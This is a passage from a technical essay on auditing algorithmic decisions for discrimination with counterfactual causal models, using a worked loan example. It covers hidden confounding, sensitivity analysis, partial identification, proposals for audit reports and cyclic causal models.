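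Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, use data from several environments, such as hospitals or schools. In each environment, they fit one equation for who receives a treatment and another for the outcome. They assume that whatever makes the first equation vary between environments is independent of whatever makes the second vary. A hidden common cause influences both equations, so their coefficients tend to vary together instead. Their earlier paper, *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022), looked for the same dependence with conditional independence tests, which lose power as the number of control variables grows.

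The newer test allows the treatment's effect to vary between places, which helps an auditor because pay gaps differ between cities. But it requires the fitted equations to have the right form. If the test rejects, the cause may be a hidden confounder, a wrong equation or places that don't vary independently, and the auditor cannot tell which from the result.

The test also suits medical treatments better than sex. Treatment rates vary because doctors in different hospitals follow different policies, but about half of all babies are girls everywhere. If the share of women among a bank's applicants varies from city to city, the main reason is probably that women are more likely to apply in some cities than in others. Suppose the test finds a larger share of women among applicants in cities with smaller pay gaps. Women there may be better able to afford a loan, which is a selection problem and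 not a hidden cause of sex.

#### Proxies and negative controls

A negative control is a variable that the supposed cause cannot affect but that a hidden factor would. In the loan case, one example is the income of the applicant's father in the year before her birth, which her sex can't have changed. If the fathers of female applicants earned less than the fathers of male applicants, then either something influenced both sex and family income or different kinds of men and women apply. This is probably the most useful test in the loan case, because it can also detect selection, but it covers only hidden factors related to fathers' incomes. For race, an auditor would almost certainly find a difference and would again have to decide whether to correct for it.

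The auditor can use a proxy, such as the value of an applicant's childhood home, to try to adjust for the hidden factor as well as detect it. She has to assume that the proxy tracks the hidden factor closely enough and does not itself affect the variables she is studying. According to Adedayo, the formal methods need further technical conditions, which are hard to check because they concern unobserved variables.

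#### Experiments

A CV experiment like Bertrand and Mullainathan's, but with men's and women's names, doesn't rely on causal sufficiency, because random assignment breaks any link between the name and hidden factors. But it measures only how employers respond to a name at one stage of a career. The loan model's $15,000 also includes schooling, earlier jobs and promotions, which no experiment on CVs can assign. An experiment could show that at least some of the gap is an effect of sex, which would rule out Model 2 in its pure form.

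### The Berkeley admissions test

Some tests allow for any hidden common cause of two chosen variables. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) applied one to Berkeley's 12,763 applicants in 1973, of whom 4,321 were women. Because the gap in admission rates between men and women disappeared within departments, the original analysts had concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination.

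The statistician William Kruskal objected that something unrecorded, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Suppose a department prefers local applicants, and most of the women who apply to it are local while most of the men are not. Equal admission rates would then conceal worse treatment of women.

The test asks whether the data could have arisen without any direct effect of sex on admission. If there is no such effect, then for each applicant it is already settled whether a given department would admit them, whatever their sex. Every woman who applied there and got in is a person it would admit. Every man who applied there without success is a person it would refuse. If chance decides who is a man and who is a woman, both sexes contain the same mix of people, so these two shares cannot add up to more than 1:

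P(applied to d and admitted | woman) + P(applied to d and refused | man) ≤ 1

The same is true with the sexes swapped. A total above 1 in any department would show that sex directly affected admission, whatever hidden factors influenced the choice of department.

Bhadane and colleagues used a public dataset covering the six largest departments. They drew a million sets of proportions compatible with the data, and all of them satisfied the inequalities. They had also proved that any data satisfying the inequalities fit some model in which sex has no direct effect, so they called the question of fairness "undecidable". Such data may also fit models in which sex does have a direct effect.

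The test could not have found discrimination here. A total above 1 is possible only if a department's share of all women's applications and its share of all men's add up to more than 1. The highest sum is 0.44, for department C, which received 32% of the women's applications and 12% of the men's. All six departments could have admitted every man and refused every woman without violating an inequality. Bhadane and colleagues also give a formula for the possible size of the direct effect. By that formula, being a woman could change the chance of admission to department C by anything from −81 to +74 percentage points.

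An auditor who allows for every conceivable hidden cause can conclude little. The original analysts reached a clear conclusion because they assumed there were no hidden causes. Neither extreme is very helpful to someone with a complaint.

The test also assumes that sex shares no hidden cause with department choice or admission, and that selection hasn't distorted the data. Bhadane and colleagues argue that allowing for selection would leave their verdict unchanged, since it only adds possible explanations. The test would not help in the loan case. The auditor already knows that sex has no direct effect on the bank's decision, because the software doesn't use it. She is unsure whether sex caused the salary gap, and the test can't settle that because it assumes there is no hidden cause.

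### What the parties can settle by agreeing

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) deal with hidden causes by letting the dataset delimit the context, meaning that it should contain all the relevant information the software uses. If a confounder is missing, the parties to the dispute should deal with it when they draw the graph. In the 2023 version, the parties first agree on a view of the situation, then an expert in the field draws the graph and a modeller turns it into equations. Once everyone agrees, whether the model is true becomes secondary.

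The bank's files contain everything the software uses, namely salary and balance, but they can still omit a common cause of both. That hidden cause can mislead the auditor even if the software never uses it, because it affects how people came to have their salaries and balances. In Model 2, the files are complete in Alvarez and Ruggieri's sense, and the counterfactual is still wrong.

Agreeing on a causal model can't make its noise terms independent. If Model 2 is true but both parties accept Model 1, the auditor will report that the applicant would have got the loan as a man, even though the bank would have refused him, and nobody will object. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept elsewhere in their 2025 paper that biased causal knowledge produces biased counterfactuals, and that results become more reliable as the model gets closer to the truth.

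Still, agreement is a reasonable way to decide whether family wealth counts as part of race, since measurement can't determine that. People who know the industry may also think of a cause that the auditor has overlooked.

Anyone who proposes a hidden common cause has to find data on it, because naming a cause doesn't measure its effect. A bank that says only "there could be a hidden factor" is making a point that applies to every study without an experiment. If the bank instead claims that well-paid women tend to borrow elsewhere, the auditor can compare the pay gap among its applicants with the gap in a national earnings survey, which includes people who never applied. A much smaller gap in the survey would support the bank's claim. If the gap between men and women in similar circumstances is about $15,000 in both, the bank will need a different explanation.

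## How much hidden confounding would overturn a finding

Sensitivity analysis lets an auditor who can't rule out a hidden common cause work out how strong one would have to be to change her answer. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the method back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The auditor assumes a hidden common cause of a certain strength, recalculates the effect, and increases the strength until the effect disappears. An expert then judges whether a hidden common cause that strong is plausible.

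In the loan case, a hidden cause could overturn the finding by accounting for just $8,500 of the $43,500 increase in the applicant's total, because her male counterpart clears the cutoff by that amount. Whether it could do this depends on which variables it affects.

### A hidden cause of salary and balance

Suppose that parental wealth raises both salary and balance, and that it is unrelated to sex. In the linear loan model, this leaves the applicant's male counterpart unchanged. The same is true for curved equations if the noise is additive:

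X1 = g(A) + U1

X2 = f(A, X1) + U2

Wealth contributes to both noise terms, so U1 helps to predict U2. Let h(U1) be the average U2 among people with a given U1. The auditor has no data on wealth and regresses X2 on A and X1. A person's A and X1 together determine U1, because U1 = X1 − g(A). A flexible enough regression therefore absorbs h(U1):

prediction = f(A, X1) + h(U1)

residual = U2 − h(U1)

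The prediction now includes part of the effect of wealth, and the residual lacks the same amount. Next, the auditor changes A from a to a′. X1 becomes X1′ = g(a′) + U1. Since U1 itself stays the same, so does h(U1). Adding the residual to the new prediction gives

f(a′, X1′) + h(U1) + U2 − h(U1) = f(a′, X1′) + U2

This is the correct counterfactual, however strong the hidden cause is.

For example, suppose each extra dollar of salary really adds only 10 cents to the balance, and the direct penalty for being a woman is $4,200. If wealthier people have both higher salaries and higher balances, the regression can still return the 0.3 and $1,200 of the loan model. The applicant's balance as a man rises by the same amount in both versions:

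true equation: 0.1 × 15,000 + 4,200 = 5,700

fitted equation: 0.3 × 15,000 + 1,200 = 5,700

Her counterpart has $27,700 in his account either way, and the bank approves him.

The argument extends to records with more features, as long as each regression includes A and every earlier feature, and A is independent of all the noise terms taken together. The regression must also be flexible enough to capture h. If h is curved, the relationship between salary and balance will have a different shape for men and women, so the auditor has to fit a separate curve for each sex.

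### Splitting the effect between paths

The errors no longer cancel if the auditor counts only some of the paths from A. Suppose the bank persuades the auditor that a woman is responsible for how much she saves out of a given salary. The auditor then changes only the applicant's salary and what follows from it, leaving the direct penalty on the balance in place. With the fitted slope of 0.3, the extra $15,000 in salary adds $4,500 to the balance, so the applicant's total becomes $227,500 and the bank approves her. With the true slope of 0.1, the extra salary adds only $1,500, so the total is $212,500 and the bank refuses her.

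A much weaker hidden cause would also reverse this narrower finding. Suppose that salaries within each sex have a standard deviation of $31,600, as in the synthetic loan data, and that the balances of people with the same sex and salary have a standard deviation of $6,000. If the two noise terms have a correlation of p, the regression overstates the slope by

(6,000 / 31,600) × p / √(1 − p²)

| Correlation of the noise terms | True slope | Total, all paths | Total, salary path only |
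|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | $233,500 | $227,500, approved |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | $233,500 | $226,100, approved |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | $233,500 | $224,600, refused |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | $233,500 | $219,300, refused |

The verdict for the salary path changes at a correlation of about 0.17. Parental wealth could easily produce a correlation that large.

Separate paths are still worth examining. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) distinguishes a direct effect of the protected attribute, an indirect effect through features such as salary, and a spurious effect from common causes. In one of its simulations, the direct and indirect effects were each about 0.8 in size but in opposite directions. The average outcomes of the two groups differed by less than 0.01, so an audit that reported only the total difference would have missed both effects.

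### Leaving sex out of a regression

A hidden cause of salary and balance can also distort the total if the auditor leaves A out of the balance regression. Suppose sex affects the balance only through salary, and the true slope is again 0.1. The auditor's graph correctly has no arrow from A to balance, so she regresses balance on salary alone. Parental wealth, the hidden cause, pushes the fitted slope up to 0.3. She estimates the applicant's total as a man at $227,500 and reports that the bank would have approved the applicant. The correct total is $212,500, and the bank would have refused the applicant.

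In this example, she should have included A even though it has no direct effect on the balance. The regression would then have put women's balances roughly $3,000 above those of men on the same salary. That difference has no causal meaning, but it cancels the error in the slope, so the counterfactual balance comes out right. An auditor who leaves out a real arrow also loses this correction.

If she is certain that the arrow doesn't exist, she can even measure the confounding. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that this is the standard instrumental-variable case, in which a variable that affects the outcome only through one cause can be used to measure that cause's effect. In this version of the loan case, women on average have $1,500 less in their accounts than men and earn $15,000 less. Dividing the first gap by the second gives the true slope of 0.1. If the regression slope is clearly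 different, either there is a hidden common cause or the missing arrow belongs in the graph.

### A hidden cause linked to sex

So far, we have assumed that A is independent of the noise. If something that lowers women's pay is correlated with being a woman but isn't a result of it, part of the $15,000 pay gap is spurious, and the auditor should not add that part to the applicant's salary.

Let d be the part of the gap that being a woman caused. With the other coefficients fixed, the applicant's total as a man is

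80,000 + d + 5 × (22,000 + 1,200 + 0.3d) = 196,000 + 2.5d

This exceeds $225,000 only if d is more than $11,600, which means her sex must have caused more than 77% of the pay gap. Her claim therefore fails if a hidden cause accounts for $3,400 or more of the gap.

That calculation assumes that the whole $1,200 balance penalty is also an effect of sex. If none of it is, d must be more than $14,000. If the same share of each penalty is an effect of sex, that share must be more than 80%.

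The tipping point also depends on the slope, even though the two versions led to the same verdict when sex was unconfounded. In the version with a true slope of 0.1 and a direct penalty of $4,200, the total is 211,000 + 1.5d, and d needs to be only $9,333 to overturn the finding.

The auditor also has to allow for sampling error. With 1,712 women and 3,288 men, the estimated pay gap has a standard error of about $940, so the lower end of a 95% interval is about $13,150. If the gap is that small, a hidden cause would need to account for only about $1,550 of it to overturn the finding.

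The $3,400 may be easier to judge as the effect of a hidden trait. If the trait is 30 percentage points more common among women than men, it would have to lower pay by more than $11,300 a year to account for the $3,400. If the difference is 10 points, it would have to lower pay by $34,000 a year. The trait also can't be a result of being a woman, as working in a lower-paid occupation may be.

Other women have different tipping points. If the two penalties are confounded to the same degree, the share of the estimated effect that must be real is

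(225,000 − total) / 43,500

This figure is 80% for the applicant, whose total is $190,000. It is 23% for a refused woman with a total of $215,000, so her claim would hold even if a hidden cause explained three-quarters of the gap. An auditor can calculate the figure for every woman she flags.

The law school applicant with a grade average of 3.9 and a test score of 42 has a weaker case. Ignoring the small effect of race on grades, that applicant needs 4.15 more points on the test, and the estimated effect of race is 4.64 points. If family wealth explains just over a tenth of that effect, and the auditor treats wealth as a confounder, the remaining effect is too small to support the finding.

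### Testing a model against a confounded rival

Kilbertus and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure for models with additive noise. Their first example uses the law school data to predict first-year law school grades, with race as the protected attribute. In their model, race affects undergraduate grades and the admission test score, and undergraduate grades also affect the test score.

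The analysis begins by fitting a guessed model in which the two noise terms are independent. It then trains a predictor on only each student's residuals, as Kusner and colleagues did. If the guessed model is right, the predictor is counterfactually fair.

Next, they fit a rival model with the same equations but a chosen correlation between the noise terms. Treating this model as true, they generate the record each student would have had as a member of the other racial group. They calculate the new record's residuals with the guessed model's coefficients and enter them into the predictor. They measure unfairness as the average squared difference between the predictions for the real and counterfactual records.

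Kilbertus and colleagues call the largest correlation they allow the confounding budget, and they look for the worst unfairness within it. With two features, they find the worst case by setting the correlation to the limit. With more features, setting every correlation to the limit may be impossible because some combinations contradict each other. For example, if one variable has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two can't be uncorrelated. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore search for the worst combination by repeatedly adjusting the correlations in the direction that increases unfairness. A user can choose a budget and calculate the worst unfairness, or choose an unacceptable level of unfairness and find the smallest budget that produces it.

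In the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably as the correlation moved away from zero, levelled off between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones.

Their second dataset came from the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service. They predicted employees' health from their satisfaction with their jobs, managers and organisation, again with race as the protected attribute. They allowed correlations among all three satisfaction scores. As before, the curve rose early, levelled off and rose slightly at the end.

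They also trained two ordinary predictors on each dataset, one using every variable and the other using every variable except race. Both scored worse than the fair predictor at every level of confounding, but the scores measure different things. The fair predictor's score is how much its prediction changes when a student's or employee's race changes. An ordinary predictor's score is the squared distance between its predictions and the fair predictor's on the real records. An ordinary predictor could score badly only because it used more information, so the comparison doesn't show that the fair predictor remains fairer under confounding.

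The curves are also puzzling, because unfairness should be zero at every correlation. In both datasets, race is independent of the noise in the rival model, and every equation includes race and all the earlier features. The errors should therefore cancel, as they do for the loan applicant, and the rival model should generate the same counterfactual records as the guessed model.

Kilbertus and colleagues suspected that a slight misspecification of the model caused the early jump in the law school data, and they attributed the final rise to numerical instability. The derivation supports their suspicion about the jump and suggests that misspecification also explains the plateau. The curves probably measure how imperfectly the equations fit, rather than the effect of confounding. One possible source of the misfit is the penalty on large coefficients that they used when fitting the models. As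 the correlation approaches 1, the rival model can reproduce the same data only with larger and larger coefficients, which the penalty limits.

The procedure should be more informative when only some paths count as unfair, because the errors don't cancel in that case. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a version for this case but did not test it. Kilbertus adds in his doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), that hidden confounding is only one of many ways a causal model can be wrong. His method still assumes that all the arrows between observed variables are correct.

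### Limits on confounding of the protected attribute

The procedure also leaves out confounding of the protected attribute itself. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for it by calculating upper and lower limits on the attribute's direct, indirect and spurious effects when hidden factors connect the attribute to the outcome, to the features in between, or to the background variables. The method doesn't assume additive noise.

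The user chooses a number, Γ, that limits how unevenly a hidden factor can be distributed between the groups. If Γ is 1, there is no confounding. If Γ is 2, no value of the hidden factor can be more than twice as common in one group as in the other, among people with the same observed background.

An auditor can apply the same limit to the pay gap. If salaries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $31,600, a Γ of only 1.14 could reduce the part of the gap caused by sex to $11,600. However, the hidden trait would have to be extraordinary. About 53% of women and 47% of men would have it, and it would perfectly separate people who would earn in the lower half if they were men from those who would earn in the upper half. The average difference between the halves is about $50,000 a year. Γ limits how unevenly a trait is distributed but not how strongly it affects pay, so the auditor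 should also ask how much any real trait could affect pay.

In tests on synthetic data, the limits Schröder and colleagues calculated contained the true effects when Γ was large enough, while estimates that ignored confounding were wrong. They then trained neural networks to keep the worst-case effects small. On one synthetic dataset, an ordinary network had a worst-case direct effect of 0.14. Training that ignored confounding reduced this to 0.06, and training against the worst case reduced it to 0.01.

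When predicting prison sentences for American drug offenders, the ordinary network gave much longer sentences to non-white offenders, while the robust one gave similar sentences to both groups. Nobody knows the true causal effects in those data, so this result shows how the method behaves, not whether its predictions were fair. These limits also apply to groups rather than individuals, so an auditor would still need a model of individual noise to answer one woman's complaint.

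### Reporting a range

In partial identification, analysts calculate the quantity of interest under every causal model that fits the data and the agreed assumptions, then report the lowest and highest values.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) used sensitivity analysis to test common fairness measures on 14 datasets. It covered wrong outcome labels, people missing from the data, and outside policies that affect outcomes, such as the interest rate a bank charges after approving a loan, but not hidden confounding as such. One test used a predictor trained to have equal error rates across groups in the Adult census data. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population were missing, the gap in error rates could be as large as the measure allows.

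Comparisons of approval rates held up better than measures that depend on later outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid. This helps the loan applicant a little, because her audit uses only the bank's decisions, which the software reproduces exactly. People missing from the files are still a problem for her audit.

Fawkes and colleagues also showed how one assumption can make a result look much more certain. In the COMPAS data, a recorded offence is an imperfect sign of reoffending, because some people who reoffend are never caught. When they assumed that recording errors did not depend on a defendant's other characteristics, the range of possible values for one error rate shrank to a single number. That assumption may well be false. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time, to see which ones determine the result.

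Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, studied the COMPAS scores themselves with a Bayesian version. Their program starts with a causal graph that allows hidden common causes. It repeatedly draws hidden variables and equations that could have produced the data, and calculates the effects under each draw. They kept 4,000 draws for each protected attribute and reported the range containing the middle 95%. In this table, the effects are changes in the probability of a high risk score:

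| Attribute and effect | 95% interval, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Race, spurious | 23 to 28 |
| Age, spurious | −26 to 32 |
| Sex, indirect | −2 to 17 |
| Sex, spurious | −13 to 15 |

Rho and colleagues accept that some of their intervals are too wide to support a causal conclusion. The interval for race is narrow because their graph has no causal path from race to the score, which makes the direct and indirect effects exactly zero and the entire racial gap spurious. They conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness for race, though they argue that people should still regard the spurious effect as unfair.

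Valério and colleagues put race first in their causal graphs, assumed no hidden confounders, and found that changing a defendant's race would often have reversed the prediction. The two studies tested different predictors, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the assumption about confounding of race is enough to determine whether an audit can find any causal effect.

A 95% Bayesian interval leaves out the most extreme 5% of the draws, so it doesn't give the worst case. How often a model appears among the draws also depends partly on what the analyst assumed before seeing the data. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the lowest and highest draws.

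### What an auditor should report

Two proposals from 2026 would make sensitivity analysis part of the audit report. One of them, *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026), proposes that institutions publish their causal graph before using a system and mark each path from the protected attribute as allowed or forbidden. The auditor then reports the share of people whose decision changes when the attribute changes along the forbidden paths. The auditor also repeats the calculation with a simulated hidden confounder at several strengths and publishes all the results.

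They tested this on 10,000 synthetic credit applicants, matched to summary statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. When they built direct sex discrimination into the data, the decision changed for 43.0% of people. Even with the strongest hidden confounder they tried, the lower confidence limit was about 21%, well above their 5% threshold for a violation. But when they deleted the arrow from sex to the outcome from the causal graph, the figure fell from 43.0% to 1.2%, and the audit no longer detected the discrimination. Adding an unnecessary arrow instead raised the figure from 43.0% to 44.5%. So a finding that holds at every level of confounding in the published results can still depend on whether the graph includes a particular arrow.

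Publishing the graph in advance stops a bank from changing its explanation after someone complains, but it also lets the bank decide which effects of sex count as harm. The bank in the loan case would mark the path from sex through salary as allowed. In the version of the synthetic data where sex affected approval only through allowed features, the software approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women, yet the measured harm was zero. A regulator would have to review which paths the bank marked as allowed, as well as the arrows in the graph.

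*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an institution rely on a causal claim only as far as the evidence supports it. The paper suggests attaching a "Causal Card" to each audit. The card lists the graph, the main assumptions, anything important that is missing, and how the institution responded. It also labels each claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved.

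Zanna and colleagues illustrate the problem by running three causal discovery algorithms on the Adult data. Two found a direct effect of sex on income. The third, which allows for hidden common causes, could not determine whether there was one. One of the first two found no path from race to income. Zanna and colleagues would let an auditor report that this algorithm identified no such path, but not that race has no effect on income.

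Each claim gets its own label, because one model can support some claims better than others. In the loan case, the finding that the bank would have approved the applicant if she had been a man is "assumption-sensitive". The narrower finding, which counts only the salary path, is "unresolved" because a correlation of 0.17 would reverse it and nobody has measured parental wealth.

Zanna and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds for their labels, so an auditor should print the tipping point next to the label. Otherwise "assumption-sensitive" could describe both the applicant, whose claim holds only if at least 80% of the estimated effect is real, and the woman with a total of $215,000, whose claim holds even if only 23% is.

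For the applicant, the auditor could write: "If the noise is additive, the balance equation is right, and being a woman lowered her salary by more than $11,600, the bank would have approved her had she been a man. The estimated reduction is $15,000." To overturn the finding by disputing that estimate, the bank would have to show that something other than her sex accounts for at least $3,400 of it.

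## When causes run in loops

The statement an auditor could make for the applicant assumes an acyclic model, in which salary affects savings but savings never affect salary. The auditor can then compute the variables in causal order, so for any given noise terms the model has exactly one solution, both before and after any intervention. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) proves this for acyclic models and shows that both guarantees can fail when there is a loop.

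Loops are common in the kind of data auditors use. Higher pay lets people save more, and savings can raise pay by letting them hold out for a better job. Police send patrols to places with many recorded arrests, and the patrols make more arrests there. Lenders prefer applicants with a credit history, which people mostly build by borrowing.

### Savings that raise pay

Suppose experts say that each dollar in a person's account adds $0.50 to her salary. They also supply the other coefficients, which are the same as before:

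X1 = −15,000·A + 0.5·X2 + U1

X2 = −1,200·A + 0.3·X1 + U2

Abduction is no harder than it was, because the auditor has both recorded values. U1 is 80,000 + 15,000 − 11,000 = 84,000, and U2 is still −800. Once she sets A to 0, though, each new figure depends on the other, so she has to solve the two equations together:

X1 = 84,000 + 0.5 × (−800 + 0.3·X1) = 83,600 + 0.15·X1

X1 = 83,600 / 0.85 = 98,353

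X2 = −800 + 0.3 × 98,353 = 28,706

The applicant's total as a man is about $241,900, $51,900 more than her own. If the auditor ignored the loop and went through the equations only once, leaving the recorded $22,000 in the salary equation, she would get the old increase of $43,500. A second pass would bring the increase to $50,600, and a third to $51,700. Each pass adds 15% as much as the one before, because 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

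The bank approves him whether or not the auditor accounts for the loop. Accounting for it changes the verdict only for women with totals between about $173,100 and $181,500, because their male counterparts clear the cutoff only if the auditor includes the loop.

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) analyzes this kind of two-variable loop in general. If the two coefficients are a and b, the equations have a single solution unless ab = 1, but repeated passes settle on that solution only if ab lies between −1 and 1. For example, if each dollar of savings added $4 to salary, ab would be 1.2, and solving the equations would give the applicant a salary of −$19,000 as a man. Repeated passes would move further and further away from that figure, but software that only solves the equations would print it without a warning.

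### What a fitted model gets right

The $8,400 difference between the two answers arises only because the coefficients came from experts. Suppose instead that the loop model generated the bank's files, that A is independent of the noise, and that the auditor fits the old model without a loop. Men's average salary is then $18,353 above women's, and their average balance is $6,706 above women's. Those gaps already include every trip round the loop. In a linear model with additive noise, changing A moves everybody by the same amounts, so the auditor gets the correct increase of $51,900 without ever suspecting a loop. (The loop makes the noise terms of the fitted equations correlated, as parental wealth did, and the errors cancel in the same way.)

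An auditor who takes figures from experts should therefore ask where the experts got them. If the $15,000 is the pay gap in a survey and the $1,200 is what remains in a regression after accounting for salary, both figures already include the loop. Solving for the loop would count it twice, and the right answer would be $43,500 after all.

The fitted model still splits the total wrongly between paths. Ni shows that this happens because a person's savings feed back into her salary, so the noise in the balance equation is correlated with salary and regression no longer recovers the true slope of 0.3. The size of the error depends on how much people's savings vary for reasons other than pay. If U1 has a standard deviation of $31,600 and U2 one of $6,000, the fitted slope is 0.315, which is close to the true value. If U2 has a standard deviation of $20,000, the slope is 0.45. The fitted model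 then shows women with about $1,600 more in their accounts than men on the same salary, although in the true equation being a woman lowers the balance by $1,200.

To estimate the loop itself, the auditor needs something that directly affects only one of the two variables. A company-wide pay rise might work for salary, and a lottery win for savings. The applicant's sex won't work, because it directly affects both. Another method that Ni reviews doesn't need an outside event, but it requires noise that is independent and not normally distributed. In the loan case, it would leave two candidates: the true model, and a model with the same two equations, each solved for the other variable. In the second model, each dollar of savings adds $3.33 to salary and each dollar of salary adds $2 to savings. The loop settles only in the true model, so the auditor can discard the other. She doesn't need to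 choose between them to compute the total counterfactual, because both give the counterfactual man the same salary and savings.

This fix depends on linearity. If savings help people hold out for better pay only up to a point, the loop magnifies the effect of sex more for some women than for others. The gap in average salaries is still the correct average effect, but adding it to one woman's salary may not give what she would have earned as a man.

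### Two answers, or none

Loops between yes/no variables can fail more completely. Let X1 be 1 if a person has a loan and X2 be 1 if she has a credit history. Suppose that lenders approve everyone with a history and nobody else, and that borrowers are the only people with a history:

X1 = X2

X2 = X1

These equations hold for a person with both and for a person with neither. If the auditor changes the applicant's sex, the equations don't determine whether the resulting man has a loan.

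Now let X1 be 1 if police patrol a street and X2 be 1 if burglars work there. Police patrol streets with burglars, and burglars avoid streets with patrols:

X1 = X2

X2 = 1 − X1

No pair of values satisfies both equations. If there are burglars, the police come and the burglars leave, but then the police go and the burglars return. A real street would still be in some state on any given day. If each side takes a week to react to the other, the street cycles through all four combinations of patrols and burglars. The contradiction arises because the equations treat events that happen in sequence as simultaneous.

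Equations with many solutions are arguably the greater worry in policing. Suppose two districts have equal crime, police divide their patrols according to each district's share of recorded crime, and they record crime in proportion to their patrols. Any split satisfies these equations, whether 50:50 or 60:40. A district that starts with 60% of the records, perhaps because of a former commander's prejudice, keeps 60% of them indefinitely, and collecting more data never corrects the error. An auditor can't use these equations to work out what the district's record would have been had its residents been of another race, because the answer depends on how the split began.

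*Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini, 2025) gives a rule for assigning probabilities even when a model has several solutions, provided each variable has finitely many values. The rule excludes models with no solution. Roughly, it cuts the loop, feeds in a random value, and keeps only the cases in which the same value comes back. For the loan and the credit history, it gives each solution a probability of one half. The rule usefully extends the mathematics, but an auditor shouldn't report its 50% as the applicant's chance of having had a loan. That chance depends on whether anyone would have given him a first loan, which the equations leave out.

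### Which loops are safe

Bongers and colleagues identify which cyclic models an analyst can use much like acyclic ones. The basic requirement is unique solvability, which means that almost every set of noise values gives exactly one solution. Even a model that meets this requirement can lose its solution after an intervention. In one of their examples, X3 cancels X4's influence on X2. Fixing X3 by intervention removes the cancellation, and the remaining equations then require X2 to equal itself plus a generally nonzero quantity.

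They therefore define a stricter class, called simple models. In a simple model, any subset of the variables has exactly one solution when the others are held at any values. All acyclic models are simple. Every intervention and every counterfactual in a simple model has exactly one answer, or one probability distribution if the record doesn't determine the noise. A linear model is simple exactly when certain matrices are invertible. For the loan loop, this only requires that 1 − 0.15 is not zero.

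*Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) describes simple models as a generalisation of acyclic ones that allows "sufficiently weak" loops. This is a good intuition but not a safe test, because the loop with the $4 coefficient is also simple (1 − 1.2 is not zero), yet it gives the applicant a negative salary. An auditor should check both that the loop has a solution and that it settles.

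To compute the total counterfactual, an auditor changes only A, which lies outside the loop, so she needs the equations for salary and balance to have exactly one solution for each sex. If she also fixes some of the features, to follow one path or to build a like-for-like comparator, the remaining equations must still have exactly one solution. Simplicity guarantees this, but a model can be usable without it. Bongers and colleagues show that counterfactuals make sense in a standard model of supply, demand and price that is not simple.

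An auditor can't tell from one date's data whether causes run in a loop. Bongers and colleagues prove that if each loop in a model has a unique solution, some acyclic model produces exactly the same observations. They build it by replacing the equations in the loop with their joint solution. The equations in the new model generally share noise terms, so correlated residuals could come from either a loop or a hidden common cause.

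### A guarantee for individuals

Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, give a condition under which an individual counterfactual in a loop is certain to exist and be unique. Take any two records, x and y, with the same noise u, and put each through the equations once. The results must be closer together than the records were, by at least a fixed proportion:

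‖f(x, u) − f(y, u)‖ ≤ κ·‖x − y‖, with κ < 1

Mathematicians call this a contraction. Repeated passes then reach the same solution from any starting point, and there is no other solution. Saha and colleagues prove that a model with this property is simple, and that it keeps the property when someone multiplies a variable's equation by a number between −1 and 1 and adds a constant. Fixing a variable is the special case where the multiplier is zero.

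Their worked example is a loop between a household's consumption C and income I:

C = 0.5·I + 1 + U_C

I = 0.4·C + 0.5 + U_I

A policy cuts the income given by this equation to 80% and adds a supplement of 1. A household has consumption of 1.5 and income of 1 before the policy. Subtraction gives noise terms of 0 and −0.1, and solving the new equations with that noise gives consumption of 1.98 and income of 1.95. The steps are the same as for the loan applicant, except that the policy changes instead of the applicant's sex.

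The loan loop also passes the test if the auditor applies it to salary and balance separately for each sex. A $1 difference in balance produces a 50-cent difference in salary, and a $1 difference in salary produces a 30-cent difference in balance, so κ is 0.5. But the result can depend on the units. If each dollar of balance added $1.20 to salary, the loop would still settle, since 1.2 × 0.3 is 0.36, but it would fail the test because 1.2 is greater than 1. Measuring salary in units of two dollars makes both coefficients 0.6, and the loop passes. An auditor whose model fails should try rescaling the variables before giving up on the model.

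The condition has to hold for every possible record, including records very unlike any in the data. Saha and colleagues accept that many real feedback systems will violate it for some records and still have a single equilibrium, and that it is hard to verify for software whose workings are hidden.

Requiring a contraction also rules out some loops altogether. Two different values of a yes/no variable always differ by a full unit, so a loop made only of such variables can be a contraction only if none of them affects any other. Cutoffs cause a similar problem. Two applicants whose totals differ by $1 can get opposite decisions, and if a loan changes a borrower's finances by thousands of dollars, that $1 difference can grow to thousands. The condition therefore fails for the loop that should interest an auditor most, in which the bank's decisions affect the records it later uses.

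### The bank's earlier decisions

The auditor can remove such a loop by giving each variable a date. Salary in 2023 affects savings in 2024, which affect salary in 2025, so no variable affects itself. Bongers and colleagues note that the processes behind cyclic models are acyclic over time, and that loops appear when someone approximates those processes or describes only the state they settle into. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) makes a similar argument for systems that follow well-behaved differential equations, but accepts static loops as legitimate descriptions of an equilibrium.

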